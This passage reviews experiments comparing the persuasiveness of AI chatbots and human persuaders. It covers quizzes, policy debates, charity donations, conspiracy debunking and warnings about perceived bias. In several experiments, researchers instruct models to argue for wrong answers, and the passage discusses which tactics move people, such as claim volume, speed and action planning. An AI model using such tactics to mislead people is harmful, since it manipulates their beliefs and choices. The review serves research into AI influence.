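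Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so a persuader with no influence would have scored 50% on average. Measured from that baseline, Claude's effect was roughly one and three-quarter times the humans'. Its lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for a right one (88.6% against 85.1%), perhaps because most people already got the easier questions right, which left little room for improvement. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62.4% when humans did.

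Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans did equally well throughout. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Participants followed Claude's suggestions 72.6% of the time before they had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer against its arguments, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People seem to have trusted the AI less once they caught it misleading them, and an experiment with one conversation per participant wouldn't detect this.

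A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a smaller overall lead over humans (62.6% against 59.3%) that was not statistically significant, although the model was still better at pushing wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment. They also looked for a cause in the persuaders' language and found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than humans did, which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point lead. The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken that explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive.

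Campaign advertisements are another human benchmark. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, randomly assigned Americans to a chat with one of four AI models, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. The subject was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The campaign-style video raised the share of participants in favour by 13.5 percentage points. The chats raised it by 20.3 points on average, and every model had a larger effect than the video. Earlier work in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

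The change between the two studies is consistent with newer models being more persuasive. It is weaker evidence of how AI compares with a human who can reply, because the person in the video couldn't respond.

### Champions and canvassers

The strongest evidence on text conversations comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The first experiment used ordinary internet users, winners of a persuasion tournament, and champion debaters. The third added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

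In the tournament, 1,154 people competed over four rounds and three weeks to change strangers' minds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on the policy positions that everyone, including the AI, had to argue. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their career.

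The table gives each group's effect compared with a control conversation, and how much further the AI moved people. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, a bonus for each conversation, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
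| Champion debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, the same prizes and type of bonus, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the same prizes, topics a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

Skill and preparation did help. The champion debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople, a difference of 3.6 percentage points, but the AI's effect was another 4.6 points larger than the debaters'.

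Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who matched the AI among the 275 human persuaders in their first two experiments. The highest human estimate was 9.9 pp, for a debater after coaching, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI in the same experiments. The researchers adjusted each person's score towards the group average because a layperson held only about eight conversations and could score very high or low by luck, but this adjustment also makes exceptional people look more ordinary. Without it, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's (debaters who returned for coaching have two estimates each). If all the humans had been exactly as good as the AI, luck alone would have produced about 16.

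Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The AI also led on all ten policy topics, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the topic (5.4 pp, compared with 7.0 pp among those who knew less).

### Donations to Save the Children

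Changes in stated opinion are a poor guide to behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with a human canvasser, an AI or a control chatbot, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers told it to present concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in earlier research on getting people to act.

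Participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The 14.7 pence gap arose because the share of participants who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

This is better evidence than a rating on a scale, because participants gave up money they could have kept. But they gave up a pound at most, and the researchers had just handed it to them. Canvassers often have to persuade strangers to give their own money, perhaps every month, and nobody has shown that the AI would be three times as good at that.

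### What participants knew about their partner

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so an announced label can't explain the lead. The same is true of the quiz, where participants were told only that their partner could be a human or an AI.

Participants could have guessed from the long, instant replies that they were talking to an AI, and those who did may have trusted the arguments more or less as a result. The researchers didn't ask them to guess, because most people took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. They did ask how human the partner seemed. When the AI had to write shorter messages at a human pace, those ratings rose by 7.5 points and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Participants therefore noticed the difference in style, and some of the AI's lead could still be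 a source effect, caused by their suspicion that the partner was a machine.

### The conditions of the contest

The rules of the chat favoured the AI in some respects. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text from other AI systems, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch during the conversation. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster, and speed seems to have been a large part of the AI's advantage.

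Debaters and canvassers also don't usually persuade people by typing. They might do better if participants could see and hear them, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. A bigger gap in the evidence may be that all the persuaders were strangers to the participants. People trust a friend or their own doctor in a way that they don't trust a stranger, human or AI.

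The participants had volunteered for online surveys and were paid to have the conversation, whereas most people wouldn't give an unknown political persuader 14 minutes. Many participants also came back for several sessions, but the AI was already more persuasive in their first. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out after meeting a human persuader than after meeting the AI, which could bias the comparison if those who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade. The AI's lead remained above zero even under unfavourable assumptions about them.

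### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. The 2,782 people from the policy experiments who answered did so five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 pp (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6 pp immediately after the conversation.

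The AI's effect did not fade any faster than the humans', so it was not a momentary effect of being overwhelmed by text. But about six sevenths of it had gone, so a campaign that wanted to change votes would need to reach people shortly before the election or talk to them repeatedly. In the donation experiment, participants received a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others.

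### Advice that people liked and did not follow

A smaller experiment from November 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the result on donations. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person.

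Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and found the AI more rational and more trustworthy by similar margins. Yet they decided to give £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after no advice. The differences in giving were not statistically significant.

The experiment was much smaller than the one with Save the Children, with about 140 people in each group, but its size doesn't explain the contrast. Based on the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and human advice runs from about 8% of the prize less to 3% more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7% of the bonus, far outside that range.

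The most likely reason is that the AI in this experiment was not trying to raise money, whereas the AI that beat the canvassers pushed every participant in one direction. Its instructions, much like those given to the human advisers, described the decision and told it to stay on the subject. The AI mostly went along with what the participant already had in mind, affirming the participant's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it named an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the humans' £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the same model how it would split the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

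Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed. Participants in the lottery experiment had a chance of winning £97, while those in the other had a certain £1, and people may part with pennies more easily. The lottery conversations with the AI lasted about four minutes, less than half the median in the other experiment. Labelling the AI as an AI could have made it less influential, though that would be odd given how much participants said they trusted it. The human advisers' skill can't be the reason, since they were fellow participants with no reward for success and should have been easier for an AI to beat than professional fundraisers.

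High ratings for an AI's advice are weak evidence that the advice changes minds. Participants in the lottery experiment called the advice convincing when most of it endorsed what they already planned to do.

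## The view that AI wins by supplying more evidence, faster

Costello, Rand and Hackenburg attribute AI's persuasiveness mainly to the evidence it gives people. In their account, people change their minds when they see relevant evidence against their beliefs, but they seldom see it because finding the right evidence and explaining it well is hard work. A language model can do that work in seconds.

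Rand told MIT Sloan, the business school where he was a professor, that someone who hasn't heard a believer's particular arguments before "won't be prepared to rebut them". In the interview carried by To Vima, he gave the example that jet fuel can't melt steel beams, a claim some people offer as proof that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Few people who doubt the theory are ready to reply that steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall, because it loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit. After hearing that reply, the believer may bring up other evidence that also needs an answer.

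In another of Rand's examples, the participant who thought Jews control the media read the AI's list of media companies and fell back on the narrower claim that Jews at least run Meta. The AI answered that institutional investors and a board control Meta, not Mark Zuckerberg alone. This was a poor answer, since Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes, but the participant's belief still fell from 89 to 20.

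If this account is right, an expert who could produce the same facts on the spot, as calmly as the AI does, should be equally effective. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, but they doubt that many people could do it.

AI systems also tend to offer evidence without being told to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined five models in everyday conversations and found that they relied heavily on logic and numbers. People discussing the same topics on Reddit more often appealed to negative emotions or to the experience of non-experts.

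### Persuasion without facts, and facts without persuasion

*Just the facts* tested the idea most directly. The researchers assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4. They told participants in one version that the AI aimed to change their minds, and asked participants in another to debate it. In other versions, the AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, or kept its explanations concise. Belief still fell in all of these versions. The effect disappeared only when the AI was instructed to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

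The AI changed beliefs when it presented facts without trying to persuade, but not when it tried to persuade without using facts. When the researchers analysed the AI's tactics, only reasoning-based ones helped explain the change in belief. The effect was also larger among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, though this is weaker support, since most people would rather believe they were persuaded by facts than by charm.

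If the groups were of similar size, each of the eight versions had about 160 people. That is enough to detect the disappearance of a large effect, but not to tell whether brevity made the AI somewhat less persuasive. An AI that can't present evidence also can't say much about the jet fuel, so the ban on counterevidence removed its ability to answer the participant's own point. A rival explanation attributes the AI's success to that ability.

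The experiment on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump complicates the result further. Costello (2025) wrote that, with few facts available, the AI encouraged caution and critical thinking instead. Belief still fell, and the comparison group in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* included people who had read a fixed fact sheet. As in the Miami conversation, reasons for doubt seem to have been enough. Counting those reasons as evidence would reconcile the two experiments, but "evidence" would then include nearly everything a sensible person might say in an argument.

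*Just the facts* also had no human persuaders, and its concise AI still persuaded people. It supports the view that evidence changes beliefs, but it can't show that supplying more evidence is what makes AI more persuasive than people.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between AI and the champion debaters by coaching the debaters and, separately, limiting an AI to a debater's pace.

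Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it and read its instructions. They could also go through their own earlier conversations, see how far each one had moved the participant, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. They then argued the same topics again for the same prizes.

For the slowed AI, the researchers delayed each reply by about a minute and a half and told the models to write messages as short as a debater's. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

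new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 50 words per message and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 40 words, which would bring its final average to 50.

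| Persuader | Words per reply | Time before reply | Full-speed AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 pp |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 pp |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 second | |

(The lead over uncoached debaters is larger here than the 4.6 pp given earlier because this analysis compares them only with the AI conversations in their own experiment.)

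The AI had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The estimated difference in persuasion was 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Coaching raised the debaters' own effect by only 1.0 percentage points, and the interval, from −0.5 to 2.5, includes no improvement. They did learn something from the AI, since they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims. But even after seeing exactly what the AI would have written, they still had to type their own messages. They took longer over each one, so their output stayed at a little over 30 words a minute.

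The slowed AI differed from the full-speed one in both length and speed, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. To find out, researchers would need to compare an AI that sends 300 words after a minute and a half with one that sends 50 words immediately. If long messages keep their advantage when they arrive slowly, that would favour the evidence account. If the advantage depends on speed, fast replies might work by giving participants less time to think of objections. Language models also usually write at length, and one forced to be brief may write worse than one trained to be brief.

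Participants' ratings suggest that the limits mainly reduced the information they received. Their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4. Either of these smaller drops could also have made the AI somewhat less persuasive.

### What the claim counts add

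Hackenburg and colleagues had an automated system pick out the fact-checkable claims in the persuaders' messages. The full-speed AI made about 37 in an average conversation and the slowed AI about 12.

They then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or AI in one of the first two experiments. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close among the human groups alone and among the versions of AI alone. When the analysis included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims were more closely associated with persuasion, so length alone is a less likely explanation.

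In an analysis of individual conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims. When they excluded the slowed AI, they estimated that humans were 0.9 percentage points less persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims, with a confidence interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more.

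None of this shows that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Averaging also removes most of the differences between individual people, so 13 averages can fall close to a line even if the number of claims predicts little about any one conversation. The conditions differed in other ways too. Debaters made more claims than laypeople, but they had also prepared for hours and argued competitively for years. The adjustment has a similar weakness, since adjusting for any feature that is common in AI's messages and rare in people's could shrink the difference in persuasion between them, whether or not that feature persuades anybody.

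The slowed AI is a poor fit for the simplest version of the account. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly three claims to four and a half. The slowed AI made 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive when it made 37 claims than when it made 12. If each doubling of claims were worth the same amount, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by between 3 and 4 pp, which is well outside the interval for the difference between them. When the adjusted analysis included the slowed AI, humans were an estimated 1.4 pp more persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims, though the interval just included zero. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or done something else well that the count doesn't measure.

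Competing on facts, where AI is strongest, is unlikely to be the only reason the human persuaders lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the participant's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. The AI outperformed these conversations by 6.0 pp, and they were no more persuasive than the ones in which humans relied on facts.

### Why more claims might persuade

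Even if the claims cause the persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues can't say how. One of the three possibilities they leave open is that the claims add up, so that a participant who reads ten good reasons for a policy changes their view more than one who reads three.

Alternatively, a single claim may account for most of the persuasion, and making many claims raises the chance of including it. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that matters to a particular participant. Twelve claims would then include at least one such claim 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), and 37 claims would do so 85% of the time. If so, a persuader who knew in advance what a participant cared about could be brief. This could also explain why a concise AI still debunked conspiracy theories. Participants had already described their reasons, so the AI could address those directly.

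The last possibility is that participants take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) gives the most hostile version of this explanation, likening AI's approach to the "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which a speaker makes too many points for an opponent to rebut them all. It notes that GPT-4o made about 25 claims in ten minutes when told to focus on facts. Stafford draws the opposite lesson from the same British experiments. He calls them good news for human rationality, because the amount of information predicted persuasion whichever strategy the researchers had told the AI to use.

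Both readings fit the claim counts, which don't measure what participants did with the claims they received. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade sooner. The AI's effect faded no faster than the humans', which is slight evidence against the Gish gallop, though too little of either effect remained for a precise comparison. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning participants to receive either many weak claims or a few strong ones. If people respond to the reasons themselves, the few strong claims should persuade them more.

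Stafford also points out that participants gave the AI the benefit of the doubt. They had no time to check 37 claims, so most of what the AI told them counted as evidence only because they believed it. An explanation based on evidence must therefore also explain why people trust the persuader, human or machine.

### Confident wording

The AI may win simply because it sounds more confident. Liu and colleagues proposed this because Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely", than the humans it beat in the quiz. They also counted weaker intensifiers such as "deeply" and hedges such as "maybe".

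Their method multiplies an estimate of how much more of a feature Claude's messages had than the humans' by an estimate of how strongly that feature predicted whether quiz takers followed the persuader. When the analysis included all the tested features together, only maximizers passed both steps, and they explained only a small part of Claude's lead.

The same analysis is also compatible with the evidence account. Claude wrote about 70 words for every 14 from a human. Tested alone, this extra text accounted for an estimated 6.5 percentage points, nearly the whole lead, although one of the two methods of calculating uncertainty gave an interval that just included zero. With the other features included, the estimate fell to 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The amount of text could therefore explain more of the lead than confident wording does, or none of it. DeepSeek's results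 also weaken the confidence explanation, because it used maximizers more often than Claude but persuaded people less. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may be a proxy for some unmeasured feature of AI's writing.

The idea had less support in the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, where the AI used fewer maximizers than the humans did. The AI also used fewer hedges, which could make it sound more certain, but its persuasive advantage did not shrink when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for maximizers, weaker intensifiers and hedges together.

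This is stronger evidence against an effect of confident words than against an effect of confidence itself. "The policy would save £3 billion a year" sounds quite confident but contains no intensifier. A persuader who makes 37 flat factual statements may come across as an expert, and the word lists would not detect that.

### Information and action

The evidence account explains opinions better than actions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, stated support changed more when people reported learning more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing the petition was −0.15. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

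Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue, the kind of instruction that produces dense, checkable claims, was the least effective strategy for getting signatures. It raised the share of participants who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 points for asking people to plan when and how they would act and 20.6 for leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

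Giving facts about the issue still worked far better than an unrelated chat, and the best strategy outperformed the worst by 7.5 points. The choice of strategy mattered much more for stated support, where some strategies had no detectable effect. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to political scientists' distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. Someone who already opposes keeping pigs in small crates doesn't need another fact about crates, but may need encouragement to fill in the form.

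This makes the AI's lead over the professional canvassers harder to explain. The AI did rely on facts in that experiment, but they were about what a donation would achieve, not about the issue itself. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about seven ways in which their partner might have moved them to give, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its lead was largest, at 15.0 points, for helping people form a concrete plan to donate, compared with 10.3 points for information about what donations achieve. Participants who had just given money may have rated everything about their partner generously, so these scores are weak evidence about the cause. Slowing the AI down would have been a better test, but the donation experiment did not do this. The finding that AI loses its lead at human speed therefore applies only to people's stated views on policy.

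## The view that people trust a machine to be neutral

The evidence account doesn't explain why participants believe so many claims they can't check. One answer is that people trust a machine more readily than a person because they think it doesn't take sides.

The argument starts from how people treat a speaker who wants something. Zakary Tormala, a professor of marketing at Stanford, told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that we tend to assume an opponent is uninformed, biased and out to win, and so we dismiss them. Some of this discounting is reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives

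new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose you think a claim has a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3. An impartial source might make the claim nine times in ten if it were true and three times in ten if it were false. Hearing it from that source triples the odds, and your belief rises to 50%. A campaigner who would make the claim nine times in ten if it were true and eight times in ten if it were false should move you only to 27%. This applies to claims you have to take on trust, whereas an argument you can check yourself should count the same whoever makes it.

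The argument also depends on people seeing machines differently from human opponents. Tormala lists three beliefs people may hold about AI: that it has no intention to persuade, no inherent bias, and access to a great deal of information. If people hold these beliefs, they should hear a machine out on subjects where they would dismiss a human, and some should then change their minds. There is good evidence that people hear the machine out, but much weaker evidence that this changes their minds.

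People do not always dismiss their opponents. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* tested replies to the political views of 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. Respectful and evidence-based replies made people more open to other views, but it made no significant difference whether the reply came from a supporter of their own party or of the opposing one.

### The machine heuristic and advice from algorithms

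In 2008, long before modern chatbots, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a version of this idea called the "machine heuristic". This is a rule of thumb by which readers assume that if a machine chose a news story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2025, *The effects of AI attribution, source priming, and story topic*).

People rely on this heuristic to different degrees. *Machine heuristic* (2024) provides a seven-item scale for measuring this reliance and identifies six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. In research on content moderation, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) found that users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues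 (2026) showed fact-checks by humans or AI to 291 American adults and found that trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive version of the heuristic.

Research on advice supports this view less well. People tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it would still serve them well, which psychologists call "algorithm aversion". The quiz takers who grew warier of Claude after catching it in a mistake may have shown something similar. However, Chang and colleagues mention the "word-of-machine" effect, in which people favour a machine's recommendation when they care about practical qualities and a human's when they care about enjoyment.

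Having no stake can also count against a persuader. A voter may take a human campaigner's visit as a sign of conviction, which a machine can't offer. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites earlier research in which people largely thought AI campaigning violated norms and were less willing to join a political discussion if an AI ran it.

### The same message from AI and from people

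Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, tested the neutrality argument in four experiments with about 2,100 participants. Each participant read a message against their own position. A supporter of vaccination, for example, read a case against it. The researchers prepared the messages and used the same text whether the label said it came from an AI or a human, so any difference between the groups was due to the labelled source.

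| Subject | Participants | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 457 | ChatGPT | Another participant |
| Universal healthcare | 449 | ChatGPT | An expert on the subject |
| Vaccination | 529 | Bard, a Google chatbot | A social media influencer |
| Gun control | 665 | PaLM 2, a Google model | An advocacy group |

In the healthcare experiments, participants rated the supposed author on three traits, and ChatGPT came out ahead on all of them.

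| Average rating | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intends to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

ChatGPT's ratings barely changed between the two experiments, so the size of its lead depended mostly on which human it was compared with. Its biggest advantage over another participant was in information, while against an expert it gained most from seeming less intent on persuading. The expert also seemed more biased than the ordinary participant, although this comparison is rough because different people gave the ratings. Tormala's summary that people believe AI has no persuasive intent is too strong, because people rated ChatGPT's intent above 5, though they rated the humans' intent higher.

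In the vaccination and gun control experiments, participants were more receptive to the opposing message, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from AI. Those who read about vaccination were also more willing to look for more information. But the job of influencers and advocacy groups is to promote things, so a machine can easily seem more neutral than they do. The first two experiments are a fairer test, and Walsh reports that AI made people more receptive in those as well.

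To find out why, Lu and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the label changed each perception and how strongly that perception was associated with receptiveness. They concluded that all three traits contributed, but their conference paper doesn't include separate estimates of how much each one did. Such estimates would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not the perceptions. A reader who liked the message for some other reason may have rated its author as fairer and better informed.

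*Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* better separates neutrality from knowledge. In one experiment, 284 people chose where to get help checking political facts, and had an incentive to choose well. They preferred AI to a source from the other party by 0.47 standard deviations, and to one from their own party by 0.23, although they recognised that the sources were equally competent. When the task was classifying shapes, 277 people preferred AI to members of the other party by 0.19 standard deviations, but did not prefer it to members of their own.

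Perceived neutrality, unlike a belief that AI knows more, can explain these choices, because people avoided even their own side's sources when politics might distort the answer, but not when the question was about shapes. However, the experiments measured whom people wanted to consult, not whether the advice changed a political opinion.

### Hearing an argument and accepting it

Lu and colleagues mostly measured willingness to engage, such as feeling receptive to a message or wanting to share it. In the gun control experiment, participants also felt somewhat warmer towards people on the other side after reading the AI-labelled message (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). But someone can be glad to hear the case for gun control and think better of its supporters while still opposing gun control. The researchers call their evidence on attitude change preliminary.

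In an experiment on political debate, polite, evidence-based replies made people more open to other views but did not change their core political beliefs, according to Storyboard18's *AI boosts online political discourse quality, study finds, but caveats remain*.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) measured how willing people are to engage with political opponents. They asked 608 American partisans to choose between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a period of time. They adjusted that period until the participant found the two options equally unpleasant. Participants had to go through with their final choice, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. They found talking to a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and talking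 to an AI playing a typical opponent as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes.

This is strong evidence that people would rather hear the other side from a machine, but weak evidence that they prefer it because it is neutral, because the chatbot's only role was to represent the other party. People may have found it more bearable because no real person was there to dislike them.

In another of these experiments, Democrats who had talked with a chatbot playing a Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs or played Space Invaders. In a repeat of the experiment with new participants, most of the added warmth had gone a week later. The ratings measured feelings about Republicans, which can improve without anyone adopting a Republican policy.

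Experiments that vary the label and measure beliefs offer little evidence that seeming neutral makes a machine more persuasive. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), participants changed their beliefs more when they thought ChatGPT was a human expert, but the ChatGPT label had no such effect. An expert can apparently seem more biased than a machine, as in the healthcare experiment, and still be more persuasive. The topics may explain part of the contrast, since Goel's experiment corrected factual beliefs, where expertise should matter more than on a question of policy.

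An AI can also persuade people who know it is trying to. The debunking dialogue in *Just the facts* worked even when participants knew its aim. Perceived intent may still matter somewhat, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

### Do people think chatbots are neutral?

One objection is that many people don't regard chatbots as neutral. The American political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers for slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people rated all the major models available by late summer 2025,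 except Google's Gemini, as noticeably left-leaning, and that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. People saw the strongest slant in Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, has campaigned against "woke" AI.

The slant that readers perceive is at least partly real. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which many models showed clear political leanings. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides.

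People may also think of a chatbot as the product of a company with its own interests. In a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Republicans and Democrats held similar views of those companies in 2024 but no longer did by May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The best reply is that an AI only has to seem more neutral than a human. Participants in Lu and colleagues' study thought ChatGPT was somewhat biased and the humans were more biased. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a July 2026 poll, found a similar pattern for intelligence. Americans who called AI better at thinking than humans outnumbered those who called it worse by only 4 points. The margin was 13 points when AI was compared with Democrats and 15 when it was compared with Republicans, largely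 because partisans rated AI above people in the other party.

People who use chatbots for news also compare them with the news media. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization*, based on interviews with 53 regular users in India and the United States, found that some worried about chatbots' bias, while others thought chatbots less biased than other sources. They were generally harsher about the media, which they criticized for bias, sensationalism and commercial interest. However, these were fairly keen users. According to the Reuters Institute, 44% of people who use chatbots trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid using them.

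Hall's method may also exaggerate how much slant people notice in ordinary use, because participants were asked to look for it. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control may never wonder which party it favours. Researchers therefore have to raise that suspicion themselves to learn what effect it has.

### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans around the end of 2025. All of them believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

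Before the conversation, a randomly chosen quarter of participants saw no warning, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased in general. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. For half of these, the researchers added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi. The photographs and his donations to each side were real.

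Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one.

These percentages may be too low. The experiment had no control conversation, so some of the 1.20-point fall could be the usual drift in repeated answers. If drift accounted for a hypothetical 0.30 points of the fall in every group, the stronger warning would have removed 38% of the real effect.

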